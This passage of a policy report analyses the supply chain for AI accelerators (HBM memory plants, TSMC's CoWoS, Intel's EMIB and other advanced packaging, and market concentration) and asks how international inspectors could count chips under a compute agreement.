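| Samsung | Cheonan and Asan, South Korea | Stacking | In production |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan | DRAM wafers | In production |
| Micron | Taichung, Taiwan | DRAM wafers and stacking | In production |
| Micron | Singapore | Stacking | New plant; Micron planned to start operations in 2026 |

Micron is an American company, but it has made its HBM in Asia. Inspectors would need South Korea's permission to visit the plants that make most of the world's HBM, and permission from Japan and Taiwan to visit those that make nearly all the rest. Singapore and the United States will become more important as new stacking plants open there. A list of sites to inspect should also include the foundry lines that make base dies, which may be far from any memory plant.

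Not every DRAM fab on the list makes HBM all the time. SK hynix's main near-term addition for HBM4 is M15X, which the company expects to reach full capacity by the end of 2026 (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (Wang, 2026) puts the first phase of Yongin at about 20,000 wafers a month, but equipment suppliers expect those wafers to go to ordinary DRAM first (张, *SK海力士HBM4后道设备订单推迟至明年，扩产节奏低于预期*).

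Outsiders struggle to tell even whether a company is speeding up its HBM expansion, which inspectors inside the plants could check by counting the machines. In October, 张 relayed a Korean report that SK hynix was postponing some orders for HBM4 stacking equipment until 2027. A month later, 권 (2026) reported in *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* that the company was discussing new orders for machines to bond, cut and inspect HBM4, which it planned to operate in the first half of 2027. SK hynix may have changed its mind, or the unnamed suppliers behind the two reports may have seen different parts of the same plan.

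### Sold out for years

SK hynix says that its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out until 2029, but that includes purchases it is still negotiating. Its long-term contracts with 14 customers cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Samsung's claim covers a shorter period but is firmer, because it has finished negotiating prices for its 2027 HBM and has none left to sell. It has also signed long-term memory contracts with ten large customers and is negotiating with ten more.

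Customers ask SK hynix for more than twice what it can supply. Some of that demand may be double-counted, since a buyer can make the same request to all three makers and take whatever it gets. Supply contracts are better evidence of demand because they usually run for five years and require deposits. They would also help an audit, since they tie named buyers to agreed volumes that inspectors could compare with shipments.

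Some customers have offered to invest in dedicated production lines at SK hynix and to finance equipment such as ASML's lithography machines, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks. One proposal concerned the first phase of Yongin. SK hynix was wary because it had plenty of cash, and a customer that paid for a line could expect lower prices and a claim on the line's output. One person also said that suppliers didn't want to "pick a horse" in the AI race and risk choosing a loser. Memory makers and customers have also discussed setting a floor and ceiling for annual prices, and having customers pay 30 to 40 per cent in advance.

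The shortage is also changing the chips. Nvidia has reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix to supply more of their HBM4 in stacks of eight DRAM dies, partly because of heat and packaging yields (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). Rubin was designed with 288 gigabytes of HBM4, in eight stacks of twelve dies. The dies for two such processors could instead supply three processors with 192 gigabytes each, using stacks of eight. Each processor would keep its full number of data paths, because an eight-die stack has as many as a twelve-die stack. The shorter stacks also have a better yield.

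SK hynix also told investors that customers reduce the number of layers so that they can build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. Nvidia may go further with Rubin Ultra, planned for the second half of 2027. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia originally promised up to a terabyte of memory per GPU but has tested samples with 192 and 256 gigabytes. The same number of DRAM wafers or gigabytes could therefore correspond to very different numbers of accelerators, so inspectors would do better to count stacks and record how many layers each one has.

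Even with these adjustments, memory may be delaying finished chips. In November, reports said that large shipments of Rubin would slip to the first half of 2027. *엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지* (이, 2026) lists a shortage of HBM and poor yields in the substrates beneath the chips as suspected causes.

New supply will take years to arrive. SK hynix and Samsung have announced 800 trillion won (about $530 billion) of spending on new chip plants, as part of a South Korean plan to double capacity within five years, according to Now Finance's *AI丨SK海力士:擬允許客戶租用記憶晶片*. But SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. Samsung says HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, need larger dies and more layers of metal wiring, so each wafer will yield fewer dies.

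The memory market has long gone through booms and slumps, and SK hynix is preparing for another slump. It plans to build the shells of its new fabs early, then open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. Satellite images of a finished building in Yongin or Cheongju would therefore be weak evidence of how much memory it can make.

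## Advanced packaging: TSMC's CoWoS and the alternatives

Logic dies and memory stacks first come together in a packaging plant, so the number of packages that leave it is close to the number of finished accelerators. TSMC does most of this work for frontier designs, using a family of processes it calls CoWoS. But other firms have made more progress in packaging than in any other layer of the supply chain. Intel has signed up large cloud companies, and TSMC is buying more packaging from contractors. An inspection plan that covers only TSMC's plants could miss a growing share of output from 2027.

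### How the CoWoS variants differ

In every variant of CoWoS, TSMC joins the chips to an interposer wafer, cuts the wafer into units, and mounts each unit on a substrate. The variants differ in interposer material, which limits how large a package can be.

CoWoS-S uses a single slab of silicon as its interposer. Silicon can carry very fine wires, which suits the dense connections between logic and HBM, but TSMC has to print any interposer above the reticle limit in several exposures and line up the wires where they meet. Large, thin slabs also crack and warp easily. TSMC offers CoWoS-S up to about 3.3 reticles. Microsoft's first two AI chips, Maia 100 and Maia 200, use this variant, according to 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026).

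CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. The polymer flexes a little, which reduces the strain between the chips and the substrate as they heat up, but its wires are coarser than those on silicon.

CoWoS-L, which Nvidia uses for Blackwell, has silicon in the interposer only where two neighbouring chips need very dense wiring. TSMC first makes small silicon bridges on an ordinary wafer and cuts them out. It places them on a temporary wafer-sized carrier, adds copper pillars to carry power and signals vertically, and fills the space around them with moulding resin. Layers of polymer and copper wiring then cover the whole surface, and the logic dies and HBM stacks go on top, with each bridge under the edges of the two chips it connects. The interposer can be much larger because it no longer depends on one unbroken piece of silicon. The drawbacks are that TSMC has more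 parts to align and that silicon, resin and polymer expand by different amounts when heated.

The change of material affects what an inspector should count. A CoWoS-S plant needs one blank silicon wafer for each interposer wafer, so purchases of blanks limit its output. CoWoS-L "wafers" are mostly resin, and one silicon wafer can supply bridges for many of them.

### Larger packages, fewer per wafer

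Analysts usually give packaging capacity in wafers a month, but a 300-millimetre wafer holds fewer packages as they grow, so the same capacity can produce far fewer chips. The table below assumes square interposers in a simple grid, a reticle of about 818 square millimetres (from TSMC's conversion) and an unusable rim of 3 millimetres. It ignores defective units.

| Interposer size | Side of the square | Packages per wafer | Packages from 100,000 wafers |
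|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 52 mm | 16 | 1.6 million |
| 5.5 reticles | 67 mm | 9 | 900,000 |
| 9.5 reticles | 88 mm | 5 | 500,000 |

Between the first row and the last, the interposer becomes 2.9 times as large, but the number of packages falls by a factor of 3.2. The number falls by more than the interposer grows because larger squares waste more space around the edge of a round wafer. In 2025, TSMC announced plans to bring the 9.5-reticle size into volume production in 2027.

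Suppose TSMC's capacity rose from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month while the typical interposer grew from 3.3 to 5.5 reticles. Capacity in wafers would rise by 86 per cent, but capacity in packages would rise by only about 4 per cent, from 1.12 million to 1.17 million a month. Computing power could still grow quickly, since each larger package holds more logic and memory. Limiting the number of accelerators by treaty would therefore not be the same as limiting computing power, and inspectors would need to record the logic dies and memory stacks in each package.

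Not every CoWoS package is an AI accelerator. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, because of demand for processors to run AI agents. The more CoWoS capacity goes to server CPUs, the more a simple count of wafers will overstate the number of accelerators.

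### Estimates of TSMC's capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity in wafers. The figures below come from analysts, suppliers and the trade press.

| Date | Wafers a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Analysts' estimates |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Analysts' estimates |
| End of 2026 | About 130,000 | Press estimate |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Market rumour |
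| 2028 | 260,000 | Press report of TSMC's plans |

TSMC has given growth rates for CoWoS capacity. In October 2024, Wei said that capacity was more than doubling that year and would probably double again in 2025. Doubling the 2023 estimate twice gives 52,000 to 64,000 wafers a month, just under the analysts' range for the end of 2025. Since Wei said "more than" double for 2024, the two accounts are roughly consistent.

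The later figures are less certain. In July 2026, Mizuho Securities raised its forecast for 2026 from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. The lower estimate of 130,000 and the figure for 2028 both come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report. The two estimates for 2026 differ by 10,000 wafers a month, or 90,000 to 160,000 packages at nine to sixteen packages per wafer.

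*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes the 2027 figure to "market chatter". In July, equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders among them, and their machines took at least seven to nine months to deliver. Equipment ordered that month would have arrived between February and April 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would then have had to install and test it. Late deliveries could easily push the target back.

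Demand gives TSMC strong reason to keep expanding. When an analyst asked Wei in July about competition from Intel, he replied that CoWoS capacity was "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Chen found that it was still short in September. In October, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, from Tom's Hardware, relayed a TrendForce report that TSMC might raise CoWoS prices by up to 20%. TSMC had not confirmed the report.

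### A yield above 98 per cent

*TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported a CoWoS yield above 98 per cent in May 2026, after TSMC's technology forum in Hsinchu. That is high for a process with so many parts. If each of the ten dies and stacks in a B300 has the same chance of joining successfully, and one bad join ruins the package, a 98 per cent yield requires each join to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time.

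At the same success rate per join, a package with twenty chips would have a yield of about 96 per cent. Larger packages also bend more and, in CoWoS-L, contain more bridges. The 98 per cent figure may therefore be too high for the newest and largest designs, even if it is right for CoWoS as a whole. It reflects only packaging losses, not dies that failed at the logic fab or stacks that failed at the memory plant.

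A high yield makes it harder for a plant to deceive auditors. At a plant that starts a million packages a month, a yield of 98 per cent means 20,000 rejects. If the plant achieved 98 per cent but reported 95, it could pass off 30,000 good packages a month as scrap. To rule that out, inspectors would have to count the rejects themselves or watch them being destroyed. A false yield figure would look much less suspicious for a process that yields 70 per cent.

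### Work passed to ASE and Amkor

TSMC has long outsourced part of the CoWoS process. It usually keeps the difficult chip-on-wafer step and sends finished interposer wafers to contractors for the substrate step. The main contractors are Amkor, based in Arizona, and ASE of Taiwan with its subsidiary SPIL. They have produced AI chips in large numbers for years, but much of that output is packages that TSMC has already partly built. If inspectors added TSMC's count to the contractors', they would count those packages twice.

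ASE and Amkor also offer their own complete processes, using interposers or bridges bought from foundries. Both firms are on a US government list of approved packagers. Neither publishes how many AI accelerators it packages from start to finish. ASE's revenue gives a rough idea of the growth. In February 2026, ASE told investors that its leading-edge packaging and testing had brought in $1.6 billion in 2025 and that it expected this to double in 2026. Some of that revenue comes from testing and the substrate step, so it can't be converted into a number of packages.

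The shortage of CoWoS is sending them more orders, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026). AsiaAI.FYI also names UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, as a beneficiary. UMC's older processes can't produce an accelerator's logic die, but they are good enough for an interposer, which has no transistors. The supply of interposers is therefore much less concentrated than the supply of the dies that sit on them.

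In June 2026, TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Chen, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, 2026). It sets a framework for TSMC to buy packaging and testing services from Amkor, according to Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026). The Arizona work is still planned and has not reached production. ASE responded to the agreement by speeding up its own expansion, according to Wang's *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand* (2026).

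An arrangement like this gives inspectors more plants to check, while TSMC remains in the supply chain. TSMC would place the orders and pay the invoices, so its records should match Amkor's. But the two sets of records would be less independent than those of unrelated firms, because Amkor would depend on TSMC for ten years of business.

### Intel's EMIB

Intel's process, EMIB, also uses small silicon bridges, but Intel embeds them directly in the substrate, under the edges of neighbouring chips. This removes the separate interposer and the wafer-sized assembly that TSMC uses. *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (권, 2026) describes EMIB as cheaper than CoWoS and easier to extend to very large packages. The newest version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, so power can reach the chips from directly below.

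Intel makes the substrates on rectangular panels, so its capacity cannot be converted into a number of CoWoS wafers. Larger packages reduce output here too, because fewer fit on a panel. Intel's new package measures about 120 millimetres on each side and has 2.25 times the area of the previous 80-millimetre class. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) explains that a substrate that wide must also stay flat through heating and cooling, or the contacts move out of line.

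Intel says it is the only company to have begun producing a nine-reticle package. Its figure is hard to compare with TSMC's because Intel counts the total area of the logic and memory chips, while TSMC counts the area of the interposer, including the gaps between chips. A package that Intel counts as nine reticles would therefore need an interposer larger than nine reticles.

Older versions of EMIB are in volume production. Intel has used them for its own server processors and GPUs and for Altera's programmable chips. EMIB and Foveros, a process for stacking dies, have together gone into more than 150 million units. Intel can therefore run a packaging line at scale, but most of those products are smaller and simpler than a frontier accelerator.

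EMIB-T is at a much earlier stage. Intel said at a briefing on 4 December 2026 that its first customer had completed a design, and that Intel had begun making initial quantities and planned a large increase in 2027. It said it had also supplied customers with more than 20 test chips during the year. Lee Seok-hee, who runs Intel's advanced packaging, said that the substrate yield was ahead of the year-end target. Intel did not disclose the yield or name the customer.

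The list of interested customers is impressive, though the commitments vary:

- Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Microsoft have adopted Intel's advanced packaging, according to 권 (2026), in *HBM 3사 검증 마친 인텔…AI 대응 첨단 패키징 강화*. That could include products other than AI accelerators, especially at Cisco, which makes network equipment.
- Microsoft announced in November that it would use EMIB for chips it designs for its Azure cloud. As 金融界 points out, the announcement gave no quantities or contract value.
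- Google has reportedly chosen EMIB-T over CoWoS-L for its next TPU, codenamed Humufish (Shilov (2026), in *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*). It has also reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*).

Google's reported order of three million TPUs would make Intel a large supplier. If TSMC ran 260,000 wafers a month throughout 2028, at five to nine packages per wafer, it would make between 16 and 28 million packages. Intel's three million would be about a tenth to a sixth of the two companies' combined total. Its share of accelerators could be higher, because some of TSMC's packages will hold other processors and TSMC may not have the full capacity all year. It would be lower if EMIB-T has technical problems and Google keeps more of its TPUs at TSMC.

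HBM compatibility has become a smaller obstacle to using Intel's EMIB. In June, SK hynix was still testing whether its HBM worked with EMIB. By December, Intel said it had validated HBM from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron for its new package class. Customers no longer have to design around a single memory supplier, though each finished accelerator will still need its own tests.

Those customers still depend on TSMC's fabs when they use EMIB. The compute die of Microsoft's Maia 300, for example, uses a 2 nm process at TSMC. When a customer combines TSMC logic with Intel packaging, TSMC ships dies or wafers and never handles the finished accelerator. TSMC's packaging records would not include the product, but inspectors could see from its shipment records that Intel or its customer had received the dies.

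### Samsung

Samsung offers both main types of package under the name I-Cube. I-Cube S has a full silicon interposer, and I-Cube E has silicon bridges. Samsung has used I-Cube in production for an AI chip from the Chinese company Baidu. In 2024 it announced an order from Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, for both 2 nm logic and I-Cube S packaging.

Despite these products and orders, none of the leading American accelerators uses I-Cube in volume. Samsung's growth in packaging depends on its foundry. A customer that already buys logic and HBM from Samsung saves time by having Samsung package them, while a customer with TSMC logic has less reason to send it to a direct competitor of TSMC. If Samsung wins a large 2 nm accelerator order, it could make the logic, memory and package itself, and inspectors could not compare the records of separate firms.

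### Where the plants are

The table lists the main plants outside China that package AI accelerators or are preparing to. It draws mainly on company announcements.

| Country | Company and site | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC: Longtan, Zhunan, Taichung and Tainan | In production |
| Taiwan | TSMC: Chiayi | Opening in stages |
| Taiwan | ASE: Kaohsiung | In production; expanding |
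| Taiwan | SPIL: Taichung and Changhua | In production; expanding |
| South Korea | Samsung: Cheonan and Asan | In production |
| South Korea | Amkor: Songdo, Incheon | In production |
| United States | Intel: Rio Rancho, New Mexico | In production |
| United States | Amkor: Peoria, Arizona | Under construction |
| United States | TSMC: Phoenix, Arizona | Planned |
| Malaysia | Intel: Penang | Nearly complete; a related plant began initial operation in 2026 |

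Packaging adds Malaysia to the audit, although the country has no fab that makes advanced logic or HBM. 권 reports that Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion on equipment and automation in Penang over two years from 2027. Intel also chose Amkor in 2025 as a partner for assembling EMIB packages. Amkor may therefore handle chips for both TSMC and Intel, and inspectors would need its records for each customer.

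In July 2026, Saleem reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that the first dies made in Arizona for Nvidia's GB300 systems would still be flown to Taiwan for packaging.

Shipments of Arizona-made chips to Taiwan for packaging will probably grow before they shrink. TSMC aims to start volume production at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the third will receive equipment in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). In 2025, Amkor planned to start production at its packaging plant in Peoria in early 2028, and TSMC's own packaging plant in Phoenix has yet to open. Until one of these packaging plants is running at scale, a stoppage in Taiwan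 would also delay accelerators whose logic was made in Arizona, unless their designers had already prepared a version for another packager.

The long route helps inspectors because customs authorities record the chips each time they cross a border, first as dies and then, if the customer is in the United States, as finished packages or servers. A plant in Peoria would bring the logic and packaging stages within about an hour's drive of each other, so chips packaged there would not generate those records.

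### Spreading faster than logic or memory

Packaging is spreading to more companies faster than logic die or HBM production. TSMC makes the main logic die for all the leading American accelerators, and the same three companies supply their HBM as in 2023. But Intel has begun initial packaging production for an outside customer, and TSMC has committed to buying packaging from Amkor for a decade.

The technology partly explains the difference. Interposers and bridges have much larger features than a modern logic die, so suppliers don't need ASML's most advanced machines or years of experience at each new node. A designer can also change packagers without redesigning the whole processor, although the parts of the die that connect to its neighbours have to match the new process. The shortage also gives customers a reason to accept the risk. James describes CoWoS as sold out through 2027 and Intel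 as the only credible second source.

So far, advanced packaging has spread beyond TSMC mainly in contracts and construction, and TSMC is expanding too. If TSMC does reach 260,000 wafers a month in 2028, it could lose some large customers' orders and still package most of the world's frontier accelerators. Intel's output in 2027 will be the first good test of the spread, because EMIB-T has to move from initial quantities to volume production that year. An agreement negotiated before then should include Intel's plants in New Mexico and Penang from the start, even though they now produce few accelerators.

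## Choosing where to count: concentration compared across the three layers

Inspectors with a limited budget would have to choose which of the three layers to cover first. By the standard measure that competition regulators use, advanced logic is far more concentrated than memory. But the logic fabs mostly make chips for other purposes, while nearly all HBM goes into accelerators, so the more concentrated layer isn't necessarily the better place to count.

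### The concentration index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and three equal firms score 3,333. Because of the squaring, the index rises when the largest firm takes sales from smaller ones, even if the number of firms stays the same.

Counterpoint Research's revenue shares give these figures for HBM:

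- Second quarter of 2025: 64² + 15² + 21² = 4,762
- Second quarter of 2026: 50² + 33² + 18² = 3,913

The index probably fell again in the third quarter. 권 reports that Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion. If Micron kept its 18 per cent share, Samsung had about 44 per cent and SK hynix 38. Samsung's own statements imply that its share and SK hynix's were roughly reversed, but the index comes to about 3,700 either way. With three firms, it can't fall below 3,333 unless a fourth enters.

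For foundries, the result depends on which chips the market includes. 金融界's *2026年第二季全球前十大晶圆代工产值环比增长11.5%再创新高* (2026) gives TrendForce's shares of all foundry revenue. TSMC's 72.5 per cent contributes 5,256 points, the next four firms add about 90, and all the others together add at most 30. If the market includes only chips at 5 nm and newer, and TSMC has 90 per cent of it, TSMC contributes 8,100. Epoch AI gives a range of 85 to 95 per cent for that share, which would put TSMC's contribution between 7,225 and 9,025.

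The last column of the table divides 10,000 by the index, which gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

| Market | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| All DRAM, Q3 2026 | About 2,800 | 3.6 |
| HBM, Q2 2026 | About 3,910 | 2.6 |
| HBM, Q2 2025 | About 4,760 | 2.1 |
| All foundry revenue, Q2 2026 | About 5,350 | 1.9 |
| Advanced logic, with TSMC at 90% | At least 8,100 | 1.2 |

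The DRAM row uses Counterpoint's third-quarter shares from 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

Packaging has no comparable set of published shares. TSMC packages so many of the accelerators made outside China that the index must be close to 10,000. If Intel packages three million TPUs in 2028, and TSMC makes the 16 to 28 million packages estimated in the previous section, the index for those two companies would be about 7,300 to 8,250.

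The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its index exceeds 1,800. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission kept those guidelines when the second Trump administration began, according to Global Legal Post. Every market in the table is above that threshold, and the index for advanced logic is four and a half times as high. But regulators use the index to judge whether a merger would weaken competition, which is a different problem from an auditor's.

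### Plants and governments

Revenue can change a lot while physical output barely changes. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was nearly five times its level a year earlier, but shipments measured in bits grew by only about 4 per cent, according to 凤凰网. Higher prices accounted for almost all the rest of the increase. An auditor who has to count stacks and dies therefore learns little from revenue figures.

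The index also doesn't measure how many plants each company has or where they are. A monopolist with twenty plants in five countries scores 10,000. Three equal firms with one plant each, all in one country, score a third as much, yet inspectors could cover them with a much smaller staff and one government's permission.

The next table totals the plants listed in the three preceding sections. It counts each company's operations in one town as a single site, so all of TSMC's fabs in Tainan count once.

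| Layer | Sites in production | Sites opening, under construction or planned | Host governments now | Host governments to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (TSMC only) | 4 | 1 | Taiwan, United States | Japan |
| HBM | 8 | 3 | South Korea, Japan, Taiwan | United States, Singapore |
| Advanced packaging | 11 | 4 | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Malaysia |

Some sites appear in two layers. For example, Samsung stacks memory and packages processors in Cheonan and Asan, and TSMC has fabs and a packaging plant in Tainan. Without the duplicates, the list has 20 sites in production under four governments, and 27 sites under six governments once the new ones open. That is a manageable number for an international inspectorate, though some of the sites are very large. Including the advanced foundry lines of Samsung and Intel would add several more sites and bring South Korea into the logic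 layer.

A list compiled from public announcements can also be out of date. Bernstein found that 22 per cent of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026 went to Malaysia, and attributed much of that to SK hynix. The only Malaysian site on the list is Intel's in Penang, where the main plant is not yet finished. The stacks may have gone to Penang for early production, to a warehouse, or to a packaging plant that isn't on the list. Inspectors would have to find out which before relying on a count from the listed plants.

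Grouping HBM revenue by host country reverses the trend in the index. SK hynix and Samsung together had 79 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and 83 per cent a year later. South Korea's contribution to a country-level index therefore rose from 6,241 to 6,889, while the company-level index fell by about 850 points. The market became more competitive from a regulator's point of view, but an auditor would have to rely more on the South Korean government, because an agreement without it would leave out about five-sixths of the market.

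A company's market share still matters to an auditor because it limits how much that company's false declaration can distort the total. If a foundry with 90 per cent of advanced logic understated its output by 5 per cent, the world total would be 4.5 per cent too low. The same understatement by a memory maker with 18 per cent of the market would lower the total by only 0.9 per cent. High concentration reduces the number of companies to inspect, but it makes the accuracy of the count depend heavily on the largest one.

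### How much of each layer goes into AI chips

Inspectors also need to know how much of a plant's output is relevant to them. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM (by value) and CoWoS capacity, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers. The methodology for Epoch AI's fuller dataset gives slightly lower shares of about 90 per cent for HBM, 87 per cent for CoWoS and 10 per cent for logic. Epoch AI said when it introduced that dataset in May 2026 that the four designers took roughly 80 to 85 per cent of CoWoS.

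The CoWoS figures differ mainly because they cover different periods, and TSMC's capacity was growing fast. The four designers used 99 per cent of it in the first quarter of 2025, and 83, 86 and 84 per cent in the next three. The May text describes the later quarters, after the expansion. The 87 per cent figure covers the whole calendar year and is closer to the later quarters because they had more capacity.

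The figure of over 90 per cent compares chip production in 2025 with TSMC's capacity about eight weeks earlier, when it would have packaged the chips. Over that earlier period, roughly November 2024 to November 2025, capacity was 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. Nvidia's estimated 377,000 wafers were 58.5 per cent of the calendar-year total, which implies a supply of about 644,000. The four designers used about 560,000 of these, or 87 per cent. Dividing the same 560,000 by the smaller supply gives 90 to 97 per cent. This matches the figure of over 90 per cent only approximately, since the two calculations also treat unfinished stock differently. For an audit, 87 per cent is the better annual figure, while about 84 per cent better describes the end of 2025.

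These percentages determine how much accelerator output inspectors would miss if some chips were misclassified. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 3.8 million 5 nm and 3 nm wafers worldwide in 2025. The four designers' accelerators used about 380,000 of them, which leaves 3.4 million for phones, PCs, networking equipment and everything else. If 1 per cent of those other wafers secretly held accelerator dies, inspectors would miss 34,000 wafers, or 9 per cent of the declared accelerator total. At the packaging stage, customers other than the four designers used about 84,000 wafers. Mislabelling 1 per cent of those would hide 840 wafers, or 0.15 per cent of the declared total at that stage, about a sixtieth of the share missed at the logic stage.

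Not all the remaining packaging capacity went to other products, though. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a row called "Other" combines purchases by companies it doesn't track, unused capacity, stock held by business partners and errors in the model. The untracked companies include Microsoft, Meta and Tesla, which design their own AI chips. In the last quarter of 2025 this row was about 16 per cent of CoWoS, or some 32,000 wafers, enough for roughly 290,000 to 510,000 packages at nine to sixteen per wafer. Outsiders can't tell how many accelerators this capacity produced, but inspectors inside the plants could, and that would be one of the first benefits of an audit.

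The buyers are concentrated too. Nvidia bought 69 per cent of HBM by value in 2025; TrendForce separately estimated 68 per cent. Inspectors could therefore check more than two-thirds of the memory makers' HBM sales against Nvidia's purchasing records.

The low figure for logic no longer holds for the 3 nm node, where SemiAnalysis expects AI's share to reach 86 per cent in 2027. That forecast isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's figures, which cover four designers and include the larger 5 nm family. If accelerators took 86 per cent, mislabelling 1 per cent of the other 3 nm wafers would hide an amount equal to only 0.16 per cent of the declared total, about the same as for packaging. The figure would be somewhat higher if SemiAnalysis's "AI" includes server processors and networking chips, which inspectors would have to separate from the accelerators.

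### The shortage moves between layers

Counting parts from the layer in shortest supply gives the closest estimate of how many accelerators exist, because companies use those parts almost as soon as they get them. Parts from the other layers can stay in stock for months. The shortage has moved from one layer to another once since 2024.

In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging was the main limit on accelerator output. The four designers used 98 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024, but only 64 to 68 per cent of HBM in 2024 as a whole. TSMC then raised its CoWoS capacity by about 70 per cent during 2025. By mid-2025, according to industry reports that Epoch AI cites, unused stock of the older CoWoS-S variant was building up, while CoWoS-L was still in short supply because of demand for Blackwell chips.

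Memory became the main limit during 2025. The four designers' share of HBM rose to about 85 per cent in the first quarter and 97 per cent in the last. Newer accelerators needed much more of it, and Nvidia's B300 has 3.6 times as much as its older H100. US export controls that took effect in December 2024 also cut off most HBM sales to China, which freed supply for American designers.

Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM in anticipation of the controls. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about seven million HBM stacks to them in December 2024 alone. Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator uses four stacks, so seven million would be enough for 1.75 million accelerators, before any losses in packaging. Inspectors at Samsung's plants would have recorded those stacks leaving, but could not have known when, or whether, they became accelerators. When buyers expect a ban, a count of parts can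 greatly overstate the number of chips made so far. Negotiations over an audit could easily prompt the same stockpiling.

Logic wafers were less of a constraint in those years, because a chip designer who needed more could outbid a phone company. Epoch AI expected the constraint to tighten as Rubin moved to 3 nm, and it did in 2026.

But packaging and memory are still in short supply. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* judged in January 2026 that the year's CoWoS expansion was unlikely to end the packaging shortage, and TSMC's later comments support that. Memory will probably stay short too, since Counterpoint doesn't expect the main new fabs until 2028.

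HBM also faces new competition for DRAM wafers because cloud companies are buying more ordinary processors to run AI agents, and those processors need ordinary DRAM. Counterpoint found that AI systems in the cloud have gone from four GPUs per CPU to two, and may approach one, according to 凤凰网. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because sales of conventional memory grew faster. Memory makers therefore have a reason to keep wafers out of HBM even while accelerator designers are short of it.

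An agreement that lasted ten years could not rely on the same layer staying scarce. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so when one layer adds capacity, another soon becomes the bottleneck. It would be safer to choose checkpoints by features that change slowly, such as the number of plants and the share of output that goes into AI. Inspectors could then use whichever layer was scarcest each year as the best check on their total.

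### Accelerators that skip a layer

Some AI chips use no HBM. Groq's chips, for example, store data in fast memory on the processor die. The first-generation chip holds about 230 megabytes, so matching the memory of one B300 would take about 1,250 of them. GlobalFoundries made that chip on a 14 nm process. Inspectors who covered only HBM plants, CoWoS plants and fabs at 5 nm and newer would have missed it. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, so chips of this kind may become more common.

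Cerebras, another American company, makes a single processor from almost an entire TSMC wafer. The processor also keeps its memory on the silicon and needs neither HBM nor CoWoS. The WSE-3, built on a 5 nm process, covers 46,225 square millimetres, nearly thirty times the logic area of a B300. Inspectors at TSMC's fabs could count these processors easily because each one uses a whole wafer, but recording one as a single accelerator would greatly understate its computing power.

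GPUs with ordinary graphics memory are a harder case. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, for workstations and servers, has 96 gigabytes of it on the circuit board around the processor. It reads data at about 1.8 terabytes a second, less than a quarter of the B300's speed but still enough to run sizeable models. It is most similar to gaming graphics cards, so an agreement would have to define which GPUs count as AI accelerators. Qualcomm's AI200 accelerator also has no HBM and instead uses the low-power DRAM common in phones.

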